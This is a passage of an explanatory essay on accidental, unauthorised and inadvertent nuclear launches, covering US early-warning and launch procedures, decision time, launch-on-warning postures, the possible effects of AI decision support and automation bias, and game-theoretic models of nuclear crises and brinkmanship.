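# Accidental and unauthorised nuclear launches in models of nuclear crises, and the effect of AI in early warning

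## How a nuclear launch is ordered, and the ways it can go wrong

A nuclear war could begin without any government wanting one. A fault could launch a missile, an officer could fire one without permission, or a president could order retaliation for an attack that isn't happening. The United States and Russia both keep missiles ready to fire within minutes of a warning so that a surprise attack can't destroy them on the ground, but this leaves little time to find out that a warning is false. Theorists of nuclear crises disagree about how much these risks matter. Some model every launch as a deliberate decision, some treat the danger of losing control as the main thing states threaten each other with, and some model the false warnings themselves. AI software that sorts sensor data or drafts options for a commander could make false warnings less common, or it could make them more convincing.

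### Four routes to nuclear war

The four routes differ in who gave the order and what they believed. (The examples here are invented.) In a deliberate launch, legitimate leaders choose to use nuclear weapons and have the facts right. For example, a government losing a border war fires at the enemy's airfields, knowing that no missile is on its way. An accidental launch comes from a technical or procedural failure, and nobody orders it, as when a repair crew crosses two wires and a missile fires. An unauthorised launch is carried out by people who lack the authority, such as a submarine captain who bypasses the locks with the help of a few officers. In an inadvertent launch, legitimate leaders give a valid order while wrongly believing that they are under attack. For example, a president retaliates after a bad software update makes a satellite report forty burning oil wells as forty missiles.

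Many writers use "accidental" for everything except deliberate nuclear war. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) distinguishes inadvertent war from accidental or unauthorised launch, but the works it cites on false alarms have titles like *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*. The meaning of "inadvertent" also varies. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of quick-launch postures, listed "mistaken launch on warning" and "inadvertent escalation" as separate dangers in a talk summarised in the Nuclear Abolition Forum's *Risks Arising from Peacetime Nuclear Operations*.

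The distinction between these kinds of launch matters because safeguards against one may not prevent another. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) lists safeguards such as locks on the weapons, authentication codes and the need for several people to turn keys at once, and rates the chance of a US launch without a presidential order as extremely low. These safeguards don't prevent an inadvertent launch, because the order is genuine, the codes match and the crews follow their training.

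### From a heat signature to a launch order

The American system is the best documented, and Barrett and colleagues assume the Russian one works roughly the same way. Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree.

The first warning of a missile launch comes from the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of Space Force satellites that detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear operations; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which would send out a launch order.

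Five ground radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, can then pick up a long-range missile in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch by Knight-Boyle's account. Radar and infrared sensors work on different physical principles, so whatever causes a false reading on one should usually not affect the other. The military calls checking one against the other "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders.

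As evidence builds, officers hold a rising series of conferences. Barrett and colleagues describe three:

1. A first indication from one sensor system prompts a missile display conference, in which operators investigate the signal. If they find it false, the matter ends there.
2. If a second sensor system corroborates the signal, NORAD calls a threat assessment conference and declares high or low confidence that an attack is under way. High confidence normally takes confirmation from more than one radar.
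3. High confidence leads to a missile attack conference, which brings in the president and the secretary of defense.

This picture comes mostly from analysts writing in the 1980s and 1990s, and practice seems to be looser. Knight-Boyle interviewed Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, who said that increasingly senior people join the call until someone brings in the president. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring in the president immediately, perhaps before any radar had confirmed the attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that an American alert goes out only when two independent sensor systems agree. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and Knight-Boyle's probably deserves more weight because it relies on the testimony of people who did the job.

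The standard of proof also drops in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) quotes Blair's account of the NORAD formula, which gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence already points towards attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. NORAD was also prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to count an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

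The president then hears an assessment of the attack and a briefing on the options, and can choose from a book of prepared strikes, ask for something else if time allows, or wait. A military aide carries the book in a briefcase known as the "football". Knight-Boyle writes that the briefcase also holds communications equipment, but the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* describes it as holding none. The president proves their identity with a code on a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon command center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute.

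Launch crews compare the codes in the launch order with codes in their own safes. Each squadron of fifty silo missiles has five crews of two officers. The votes of two crews are enough to fire, so the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused. Silo missiles can launch two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines need about fifteen minutes, or twelve according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

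### Decision time

A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about thirty minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the control of nuclear forces. Decision time is the part of the flight time that a leader can use, from a credible warning to the last moment at which the forces can still carry out a launch order.

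Radar confirmation takes the first ten minutes of the half hour. A 1975 report by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision to the missiles' reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. That leaves roughly thirteen minutes for the conferences, the briefing, the identity check and the decision itself. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates that the president would have under ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Blair said roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, and the nuclear policy analyst Jeffrey Lewis allows "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. The estimates probably differ because each source subtracts a different amount of time for the briefing.

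Barrett and colleagues took ranges for their model from earlier work by Wallace, Crissey and Sennott. Each cell gives the lowest, most likely and highest value in minutes.

| Apparent attack | Two types of sensor must agree | One type of sensor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| On the US, land-based missiles | 8 / 15.25 / 22.5 | 15 / 20.25 / 25.5 |
| On the US, submarine missiles | 0 / about 0 / 2.5 | 0 / 3.25 / 5.5 |
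| On Russia, land-based missiles | 2 / 11 / 20 | 9 / 16 / 23 |
| On Russia, submarine missiles | 0 / about 0 / 1 | 0 / about 0 / 1 |

The figures for land-based missiles allow more time than the other estimates, partly, it seems, because they count from when the sensor evidence crosses the threshold rather than from when the president has been briefed. The submarine figures are alarming because, when missiles are fired from close by, waiting for a second type of sensor uses up nearly all the available time.

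Congress was worried enough about this that its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 ordered a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. Chambers, Warden and colleagues, who carried out the study, recorded separate concerns about a launch on a false warning and about a rushed, badly judged response to a real attack.

### Launch on warning and launch under attack

Launch on warning and launch under attack both mean firing after sensors report an attack and before it lands. Barrett and colleagues distinguish them by the evidence required. Launch on warning requires a report from either satellites or radar, while launch under attack requires reports from both, which takes longer but screens out more false alarms. Their model assumes that both countries use launch under attack in normal times and launch on warning in a crisis, though they acknowledge a debate about whether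 and when either country has adopted either posture.

Official sources have used "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" inconsistently. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, while Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, used "launch under attack" for a launch that commanders would delay until they had confirmation. *Let's go No-LOW*, a 2004 article, reports that the Pentagon's "launch under attack" means exactly the same as launch on warning, but that Russian military experts commonly take the phrase to mean a strike after nuclear explosions on their own soil. Russian officials could therefore understand an American promise about "launch under attack" quite differently from how it was meant.

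The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the most recent formal statement of policy, says the United States keeps the capability to launch during an attack but "does not rely on" it, and has forces that can absorb a first strike. A Reagan directive said much the same forty years earlier, and added that Soviet planners should stay uncertain about what the United States would do. It is unclear whether the current administration holds to the 2022 wording. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) explains that the Pentagon is conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of a new posture review.

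Under either posture, a sensor error can start a war. If a country waits for the warheads to land, it learns that an alarm was false when half an hour passes without an explosion. A leader who means to fire before they land has to act on the warning alone. Around 1960, planners at the US National Security Council noted that bombers could be recalled and missiles could not, and they doubted that the country should fire missiles solely on a warning system's report. In 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, wanted to remove launch under attack from the war plan because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

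There are serious arguments for keeping the option to launch on warning. Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that it made an attack on American silos risky and unattractive for the Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service reports that defenders also say the president can always wait, and that nobody is likely to interpret an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. This last point is fairly convincing in peacetime but much less so in a crisis, when everyone expects the worst and the formula for high confidence requires less evidence.

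### Crisis stability

Brown's argument is about crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis has a reason to use nuclear weapons first. Crisis stability depends on the first-strike advantage, which is how much less bad it is to strike first than to be struck first. If one strike could destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles, the advantage is large, and each side may fire simply because it expects the other to. If both sides have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, firing first gains little. Missile submarines at sea contribute most to this capability because they are hard to find.

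Being ready to launch on warning reduces the advantage of striking first, because the attacker may hit empty silos, but it also makes an inadvertent launch more likely. A posture can therefore improve crisis stability, strictly defined, and still make nuclear war more likely overall. In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense argued that taking silo missiles off alert "could undermine crisis stability" by giving an adversary more reason to attack. It did not define the term. It discussed mistaken launches separately, citing redundant sensors and time for deliberation, and did not weigh the two risks against each other.

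### False alarms and missed detections

A warning system can report an attack when there is none (a false alarm, or false positive) or fail to report a real one (a missed detection, or false negative). With a given sensor, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a satellite scores every bright spot from 0 to 100 and reports a missile at 50 or above. One harmless spot in 1,000 scores that high, as do 99 real missiles in 100. Operators who are tired of false alarms raise the threshold to 70. The satellite then reports only one harmless spot in 100,000, but it misses 10 real missiles in 100, up from one. Because the scores of harmless spots and real missiles overlap, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more missiles, and lowering it does the reverse.

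Adding a second sensor does better. If a radar has the same error rates as the satellite had at 50, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree reduces false alarms to one in a million, though the pair misses about two real missiles in 100. Accepting a report from either one reduces misses to one missile in 10,000 but raises false alarms to about one in 500. In this example, switching from "both" to "either" in a crisis multiplies false alarms by two thousand. Real error rates won't be this tidy, and the two sensors' errors may share a cause, in which case the second sensor helps less than these figures suggest.

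Whether a missed attack or a false alarm is worse for a country depends on how much of its arsenal would survive a first strike. A country with a secure second-strike capability could miss the start of an attack and still retaliate. One that depends on silo missiles has more reason to fear missing an attack, and so to accept more false alarms.

### What "AI" covers

The oldest kind is rule-based automation, in which programmers set the rules in advance. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* includes the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network for air defence, among the warning systems of the 1950s. Software still does much of this work. Saltini and colleagues describe programs that merge raw sensor feeds and assess threats, and alerts that escalate automatically when the data pass preset thresholds, like the bar at 50 in the example above.

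A machine learning system learns from examples how to classify data. It could distinguish missile launches from normal activity in sensor data, or combine satellite and radar readings faster than present methods do. In principle, it could reduce false alarms and missed attacks at the same time, as a better sensor would.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would be used at a later stage, in decision-support software, which sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options for a human who decides. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, worries less about a model inside the nuclear command system than about one outside it, whose output enters an intelligence assessment and reaches the president without a label identifying its source.

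Shanahan, a retired US general, also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. He expects it to be strongest under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, which are typical of a missile attack conference.

American policy requires a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress added in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out those decisions. These rules would stop a machine from launching on its own. They offer less protection against an inadvertent launch, because the president is already in the loop but believes a false warning and has only a few minutes to decide.

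## Crisis models in which every launch is a decision

Many formal models of nuclear crises leave out missiles that fire because of a fault and presidents who decide to retaliate because they mistakenly believe their country is under attack. In these models, each player is a whole country, its forces do exactly what its leader chooses, and nuclear war starts only if someone prefers it to the alternatives. Only some of the models' conclusions depend on the assumption that accidents don't happen.

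### Which crises the assumption fits

The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort nuclear crises by two variables. One is whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, for instance because its arsenal might not survive an attack. The other is controllability, or whether leaders consciously decide on every step of escalation. A controllable crisis can still end in nuclear war if a leader chooses it.

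| Type of crisis | Incentive for first use | Controllable | Likeliest route to nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Weak | Yes | None is likely |
| Staircase | Strong | Yes | A leader decides to go first |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | No | Events run out of control |
| Firestorm | Strong | No | Either of these |

Models of stability-instability and staircase crises leave out accidents. The staircase model follows the strategist Herman Kahn, who described escalation as a ladder that governments climb on purpose. Kahn allowed for nuclear use that looks like an accident, but only as a deliberate act that a government might want to disguise.

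Real crises fit these categories loosely. Bell and Macdonald classify the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan as a staircase crisis, and it is one of their model cases for deliberate escalation. They count it as controllable on balance because India kept its fissile material and delivery vehicles under separate authorities, Pakistan had made its red lines fairly clear, the fighting stayed in a small area and the two governments kept talking. But they acknowledge that Pakistan had delegated some control over its weapons, which made accidental use more likely.

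### When it pays to strike first

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 80 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first and 0 if there is no war. Let *p* be the chance that the other side attacks if the state waits. The state then loses 100*p* on average by waiting and 80 for certain by striking, so it attacks only if it puts *p* above 0.8. At even odds, it loses 50 on average by waiting, which is clearly better than striking.

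In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. The first-strike advantage here is 20. If better missiles raised it to 60, the loss from striking first would fall to 40 and the threshold to 0.4.

The rule assumes that a state loses nothing if peace holds, but it may have to make a concession to end the crisis. If the concession is a loss of 20, the expected loss from waiting is 20 + 80*p* and the threshold falls to 0.75. The rule also assumes that a state that decides to strike will always strike first. If both sides might fire at once, each losing 90, the expected loss from striking is 80 + 10*p* and the threshold rises to about 0.89.

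Simultaneous launch decisions also matter because the same weapons and payoffs can then lead to either peace or nuclear war, depending on what each side expects. In *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager 2015), two states already fighting a conventional war decide simultaneously whether to launch. With the payoffs above, if each is sure the other will fire, each loses 90 by firing and would lose 100 by waiting, so both fire. If each is sure the other will wait, both wait and lose nothing. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill 1990) describes this structure as a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating but each may defect out of fear that the other will.

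The threshold rule doesn't depend on why an attack might come. A missile launched by a rogue colonel does as much damage as one launched by a president, so both belong in *p*. But the models in this family include only the rival leader's deliberate choices. Kroenig and Trager mention in a footnote that accidents, misunderstood warnings and unauthorised use could also lead to nuclear war, and then set them aside.

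### Powell's completely stable games

The political scientist Robert Powell proved that a large first-strike advantage need not make a crisis dangerous. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) studied games that are "completely stable" although both sides would rather strike first than second. In *Stability and the lack of control*, a chapter of a 1990 book that later went online, Powell (2009) states more starkly that in every game of a large class, the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero.

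A small invented game shows how this can happen. Two states alternate for ten turns, and on each turn the state moving can strike or wait. Both can see everything the other does, and the crisis is over if neither has struck by the end. The state moving on turn ten would lose 80 by striking and nothing by waiting, so it waits. The state moving on turn nine can work this out, so it expects no attack and also waits. The same reasoning applies all the way back to turn one. It would still apply if a state lost only 1 by striking first and 100 by being struck, because neither state would ever have a reason to expect an attack.

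Powell's proof is far more general and relies on four conditions that together ensure stability. These conditions have to exclude accidents, because the probability of war could not be zero if a fault, a mistaken warning or a disobedient officer had even a one-in-a-million chance of starting a nuclear war. The result is about what leaders would choose, so it can't be evidence that a real crisis is safe.

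The result also depends on what each side knows. O'Neill classifies Powell's 1989 model as a game of complete information, in which each side knows the other's options and preferences. O'Neill observes that when players have full information and foresight, escalation tends to look like a tool each side uses for its own ends. When modellers limit the players' knowledge or judgement, the players usually get drawn into a spiral of moves and responses.

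Later work partly supports this. Jerome Bracken and Martin Shubik, whom O'Neill credits with extending Powell's model, added detail to an escalation game and solved it again. In *Crisis stability games* (1993), they found that the solution could switch from no pre-emption to pre-emption, depending on the structure of the game and on how bad each outcome was. Wagner (1991), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, combined an incentive to strike first with incomplete information. In those models, a state can rationally aim weapons at the enemy's arsenal to convince the enemy that it might attack as a last resort, but a nuclear war that starts this way still results from somebody's decision.

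### More than two nuclear powers

Powell's basic result covers two superpowers. With *M* superpowers, Powell shows that none will strike as long as the threshold for pre-emption exceeds (*M* – 1)/*M*. This threshold is how inevitable an attack must seem before a state is justified in striking first, and it corresponds to the 0.8 worked out above. A threshold of 0.8 is high enough with four superpowers, where it must exceed 3/4, but not with five, where it must exceed 4/5.

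The fraction makes sense because only one state can strike first. Suppose that war is certain and that four powers agree on how likely each of them is to start it. Those four chances add up to 1. Each state's chance of being attacked first is 1 minus its own chance of starting the war, so these chances add up to 3 and average 0.75. At least one state must be at or below that average, which is under the 0.8 threshold, so that state won't strike. The other three then average about 0.67, so another state won't strike either, and so on until nobody is left to start the war. With five powers the average is exactly 0.8, so all five could be at the threshold and the argument doesn't rule any of them out. This is a sketch, not Powell's proof, and it assumes that one state's waiting doesn't make the others more likely to attack.

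A crisis involving all nine of today's nuclear states would need a threshold above about 0.89, which means that striking first could be at most about 11% less bad than being struck. A crisis among all nine is hard to imagine, but one among three or four is plausible. The threshold also depends on the stakes. If ending the crisis requires the concession worth 20 described earlier, the threshold is 0.75, which is enough for three powers but not for four. If a crisis fails the test, this particular guarantee of peace no longer applies, but war won't necessarily follow.

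### Threats of retaliation

In *Optimal Threats* (1987), Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour asked how harsh a threat has to be to stop a crisis from getting worse. They started from Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In their version, each player can choose any level of non-cooperation instead of just swerving or driving on. The player who has been less aggressive may then retaliate, and the game ends. If both have been equally aggressive, neither can retaliate.

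In *Threat Escalation and Crisis Stability*, Brams and Kilgour (1987) model two states that have already escalated and want to stabilise the situation before it gets out of control. A sufficient threat can keep both states at the new, more hostile status quo. At some points, though, neither state can deter the other without escalating its own threats.

In *Winding Down if Preemption or Escalation Occurs*, Brams and Kilgour (1987) did bring chance into one of their models, but only as a probability that a conflict subsides by itself. They found that as this probability rises, the threat of retaliation has to grow at an increasing rate to keep deterrence stable. As a simplified example, suppose aggression gains a state 10, so the expected punishment has to exceed 10. If conflicts never subside by themselves, a punishment slightly above 10 is enough. If half of them do, it has to be above 20,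 and if nine in ten do, above 100. The players still control their own forces throughout.

In *Threat Escalation and Crisis Stability* (2009, first printed in 1989), Patrick James and Frank Harvey tested the crisis model on superpower confrontations between 1948 and 1979. They placed each action on a scale from 0 for a nuclear strike to 1 for full cooperation, with minor clashes through proxies at 0.39 and political acts at 0.80. The results were mixed. The superpowers' responses usually didn't exceed the level that the model recommended, but a superpower whose response reached that level was more often satisfied with the outcome. Since none of these crises led to nuclear war, threats as strong as the model recommends can't have been necessary to avoid one.

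We can't learn much about accidents from this test. According to James and Harvey, Brams and Kilgour said they were not modelling how a crisis reaches its final position. Accidents happen along the way, while forces are on alert and moving. James and Harvey also raise the objection that a government isn't a single person, and cite the political scientist Michael McGinnis's reply that states come closest to acting like one in long rivalries. That is a reasonable defence of treating a cabinet as one player, but it doesn't show that a cabinet controls every missile crew.

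Frank Zagare and Kilgour developed a different approach, which they call perfect deterrence. They objected to models built on Chicken because all-out war is the worst outcome for everyone in that game. If that is true, carrying out a threat of nuclear retaliation is never rational, and a sensible opponent shouldn't believe it. Zagare and Kilgour count a threat as credible only if the state would prefer to carry it out when the time came. In their models, some states would and others wouldn't, and opponents are unsure which kind they are facing.

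For example, suppose a challenger gains 10 if the defender gives way and loses 100 if the defender fights. The challenger breaks even when the chance of a fight is 1 in 11, so a defender who seems more than about 9% likely to fight will deter it. War can happen in this theory because the challenger underestimates the defender's willingness to fight, which is a mistake about preferences rather than a misread radar screen. As in the other models, the defender retaliates if and only if it wants to.

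### Adding a small chance of accident

The best argument for leaving accidents out is that it isolates the incentives. When a model without accidents produces a war, the modeller knows that the incentives caused it, which wouldn't be clear if the model also included accidents. Powell similarly argues that if we know which conditions guarantee stability, we also know where instability could come from. Without this simplification, it would have been hard to show that a first-strike advantage isn't enough to cause war.

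Suppose that an accident can start a nuclear war with some small probability that nobody controls. If that probability is the same whatever a state does, it can't change what the state prefers. Take the challenger above and add a 1% chance of accidental war whether or not it makes its challenge. Both options get worse in the same way, and the defender still needs to seem about 9% likely to fight. So the basic conclusions about deterrent threats still hold, both in perfect deterrence and in Brams and Kilgour's models.

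Pre-emption differs a little because waiting exposes a state to accidents that a first strike might prevent. The threshold of 0.8 still holds, but the accident risk now counts towards it. In the ten-turn game, suppose each turn carries a 1% chance of an accidental war in which both sides lose 100. The average loss from waiting through all ten turns is about 10, far less than 80, so Powell's insight about incentives still holds in this example and nobody strikes. But the chance of nuclear war rises from zero to about 10%.

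If the crisis lasted 161 turns, the total accident risk would pass 80% and striking on the first turn would be the better option, unless the state could get out of the crisis some other way. That case is extreme, but fear can also build without such a high accident rate. O'Neill describes a model by the economist Barry Nalebuff in which each side's estimate of the chance that the other will strike depends on what it thinks the other fears. An outside event makes these estimates rise until they reach an equilibrium.

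These models are less reliable for comparing nuclear postures. Suppose that being ready to launch on warning raises the loss from striking first from 80 to 95, but also raises the chance of a mistaken launch during a crisis from 0.1% to 1%. In a model without accidents, the new posture looks better because a side must think an attack is 95% likely, rather than 80%, before it strikes first. But if neither side thought an attack was close to 80% likely, neither would have struck under the old posture either, and the only real change is that accidental war is ten times as likely. A model that leaves out accidents therefore can't be used to choose between these postures.

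The conclusions are easiest to overturn when the risk of an accident depends on what states do. Kroenig and Trager try to explain the stability-instability paradox, the idea that states with secure nuclear arsenals feel freer to fight conventional wars. Their model supports it, because states avoid conventional war when they expect a nuclear first strike to follow. But they acknowledge that the result can reverse if nuclear war happens by chance and becomes more likely as the fighting gets worse. The stronger side may then hold back for fear of an accident, which makes fighting more attractive to the weaker side.

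Kroenig and Trager think this reversal is the exception, but their data give that view only modest support. They found that when pairs of nuclear-armed states moved from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance between 1950 and 1992, the shift was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. However, the data include only 46 disputes, some of them no more than threats. The basic measure also counts a pair as stable if each state can deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland, regardless of how well either side controls its forces.

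The same dependence changes the deterrence example. If the challenge itself raises the chance of accidental war from 1% to more than 10%, the challenger is better off doing nothing, even if it is certain that the defender would never choose to fight. Theorists of brinkmanship build on this possibility that the risk of accidental war can deter a challenge.

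## Brinkmanship models, in which the risk of accident is the threat

When two countries can destroy each other, neither can easily make a credible threat to start a nuclear war on purpose, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Yet nuclear powers still frighten each other into concessions. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained how this could work. A government that would never choose nuclear war might still choose to run a risk of one, and its opponent might give way to escape that risk. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". Brinkmanship is the use of such threats to coerce an opponent by raising the risk, shared by both sides, that events get out of control.

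### How a risk can be a threat

One of Schelling's examples is a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker wouldn't believe a threat to crash deliberately, but at high speed the car may crash even if the driver doesn't want it to. The threat works only because the risk of a crash rises gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below sixty and certain to skid at sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know that. The risk also has to be low enough for the driver to accept while the hitchhiker decides.

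In the nuclear case, the danger comes from false alarms, mechanical failures, panic, "mischief" and misread intentions. Schelling thought all of this probably gets worse in a crisis, when forces go on alert and each side worries that the other will strike first. For example, the NORAD formula required less sensor evidence in a crisis. A country that starts a crisis therefore exposes itself to this danger even if it is sure its opponent would never retaliate on purpose.

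To raise the risk of war, a government has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending troops, bringing in new weapons or widening the fighting. Announcing that the risk has gone up from 2% to 7% isn't enough. Schelling argued that the small Western forces in Europe might deter a Soviet attack even if they couldn't stop one, because fighting them would make a general war more likely. Threatening a limited risk is also safer than threatening certain war, in case the opponent ignores the threat. A government that has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of general war will very likely avoid it, while one that has threatened certain war must either fight or lose its credibility.

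Schelling's purest version is an imaginary box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and if the wrong number comes up, the box starts a total war. Its owner can't switch it off until the opponent complies. In a footnote, Schelling suggests that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is, because the opponent gains nothing by waiting to see whether the owner loses their nerve. Researchers have since tested this idea in experiments. Schelling's argument assumes that the opponent believes the threat and that the chance of the box starting a war is no higher than the owner claims.

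### Resolve

How much risk will a state run? Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike that it will accept in order to prevail. Suppose it gains *w* if it prevails, loses *s* if it quits and loses *d* if the crisis ends in nuclear war. If running a risk *r* were certain to make the other side back down, the state would expect *w*(1 – *r*) – *dr* from running it and –*s* from quitting. It is therefore willing to run the risk as long as

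*w*(1 – *r*) – *dr* ≥ –*s*

Rearranging gives *r*(*w* + *d*) ≤ *w* + *s*, so the largest acceptable risk is

*R* = (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*)

With *w* = 10, *s* = 10 and *d* = 990, resolve is 20/1,000, or 2%. At that risk, the state's expected payoff is 9.8 – 19.8 = –10, the same as if it quit. Resolve would rise to about 4% if the dispute mattered twice as much (*w* = *s* = 20), or fall to about 1% if nuclear war were twice as bad instead (*d* = 1,980).

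The formula shows why one of two nuclear-armed countries can still have an advantage over the other. Even if both would suffer equally terrible losses in a nuclear war, the one that cares more about the dispute will accept more risk to win it.

### Why a crisis needs uncertainty

Suppose that one state has a resolve of 2%, the other has a resolve of 5%, and both know it. The first state can't win, because it will have to give way at 2% and the second is prepared to go further. It might as well concede at the start and avoid the danger, so there is no crisis. Powell points out that the states don't need to know the exact figures, as long as both know which of them is more resolute.

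Crises therefore happen in this model only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. As the crisis continues, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had assumed, until one gives up or events get out of control.

Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which states bid with risk instead of money. If one state is willing to accept a risk of up to 1% and the other up to 3%, the second wins, but both run a risk of 1%, because the crisis ends when the first one quits. Because the loser also runs this risk, a state that is sure to lose doesn't bid.

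States should usually bid much less than their resolve. If holding on means the risk rises by half a percentage point, the state with a resolve of 2% should hold on only if the other side has at least about a 25% chance of giving way in the meantime. If that chance is only 10%, the state should quit, even though the extra risk is just a quarter of what it would accept for a certain victory. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of about 1.5%. Powell chose the inputs only to illustrate the model, so this isn't an estimate for real crises.

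Brinkmanship theory doesn't require leaders to be bold, which answers the common complaint that leaders in real crises tend to be cautious. A leader may hate every increase in the danger and still think that backing down is worse.

In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), Powell modelled crises under mutual destruction as bargaining between imperfectly informed states, partly to give the idea of resolve a better foundation. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), he concluded that calling a crisis a contest of resolve is misleading, because when both sides are uncertain, the more resolute state may lose, and greater resolve can even make a state less likely to win. In the 2003 model, reputation matters as well as resolve, since a state that others believe to be tough can push harder.

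Another result from the 1988 article is that reducing misperception may make a crisis less stable. The 2003 model suggests one explanation. If everyone wrongly thinks that one state is weak, it looks clear who would win and the crisis is fairly safe. If they then learn that the state is tougher than it looked, the outcome becomes less clear, so both sides may hold on for longer.

### When danger rises faster

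In most of these models, the risk of disaster grows with time. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, found that a crisis in which the risk grows faster need not be more dangerous. As Powell explains the result, states care about how much risk they run, not how many days they hold out, so they drop out sooner when the risk grows faster.

For example, a state willing to accept a 1.5% risk of an accident holds out for fifteen days if the risk rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and for three days if it rises by 0.5 points a day. The total risk is 1.5% either way. For early warning, this would mean that replacing an unreliable system with a better one makes crises longer but no safer.

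That conclusion depends on leaders knowing how fast the danger is rising. Suppose a software fault raises the daily increase from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points and nobody notices. The state still holds out for fifteen days, and the total risk is 7.5%. Leaders must also be able to withdraw quickly. If withdrawing takes five days, they run a 2.5% risk at the faster rate even if they decide to withdraw immediately. Nalebuff's result therefore seems more plausible for dangers that leaders can see, such as warships manoeuvring close together, than for faults inside a warning system.

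### Military strength

In the 2003 model, each state decides only when to stop, and the strength of its army makes no difference. Powell acknowledged that states might be able to speed up or slow down the growth of the risk, but thought that including this "would complicate the analytics enormously". *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) added a trade-off between power and risk, in which using more military force helps a state in the fighting but makes escalation more likely. A challenger then uses less force the more likely it is that the defender is the more resolute side. If each increase in force brings a larger increase in nuclear risk, intense fighting becomes less likely but low-level fighting becomes more likely. This is a version of the stability-instability paradox in which the risk of escalation causes both changes.

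Recent work still uses the trade-off. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening limited conventional success, provided it has a military option that can succeed without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect.

### Schram's model of a war that might turn nuclear

Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, questions the assumption that more force always means more risk. In Schram's model, a defender first decides how heavily to arm, which determines *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something from the defender, such as territory, and the defender decides whether to fight. Neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over it, but a conventional war could become nuclear by accident or through inadvertent escalation.

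The model uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is how likely something is to happen in the next moment, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard rate for a nuclear exchange is a constant, *n*. The hazard rate for an ordinary military victory by either side is *a*/(*p*(1 – *p*)), where *a* sets how quickly wars tend to end. This second rate is lowest when the two sides are evenly matched, so even wars last longest and leave the most time for something to go wrong. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is the nuclear rate divided by the sum of the two:

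*n* / (*n* + *a*/(*p*(1 – *p*)))

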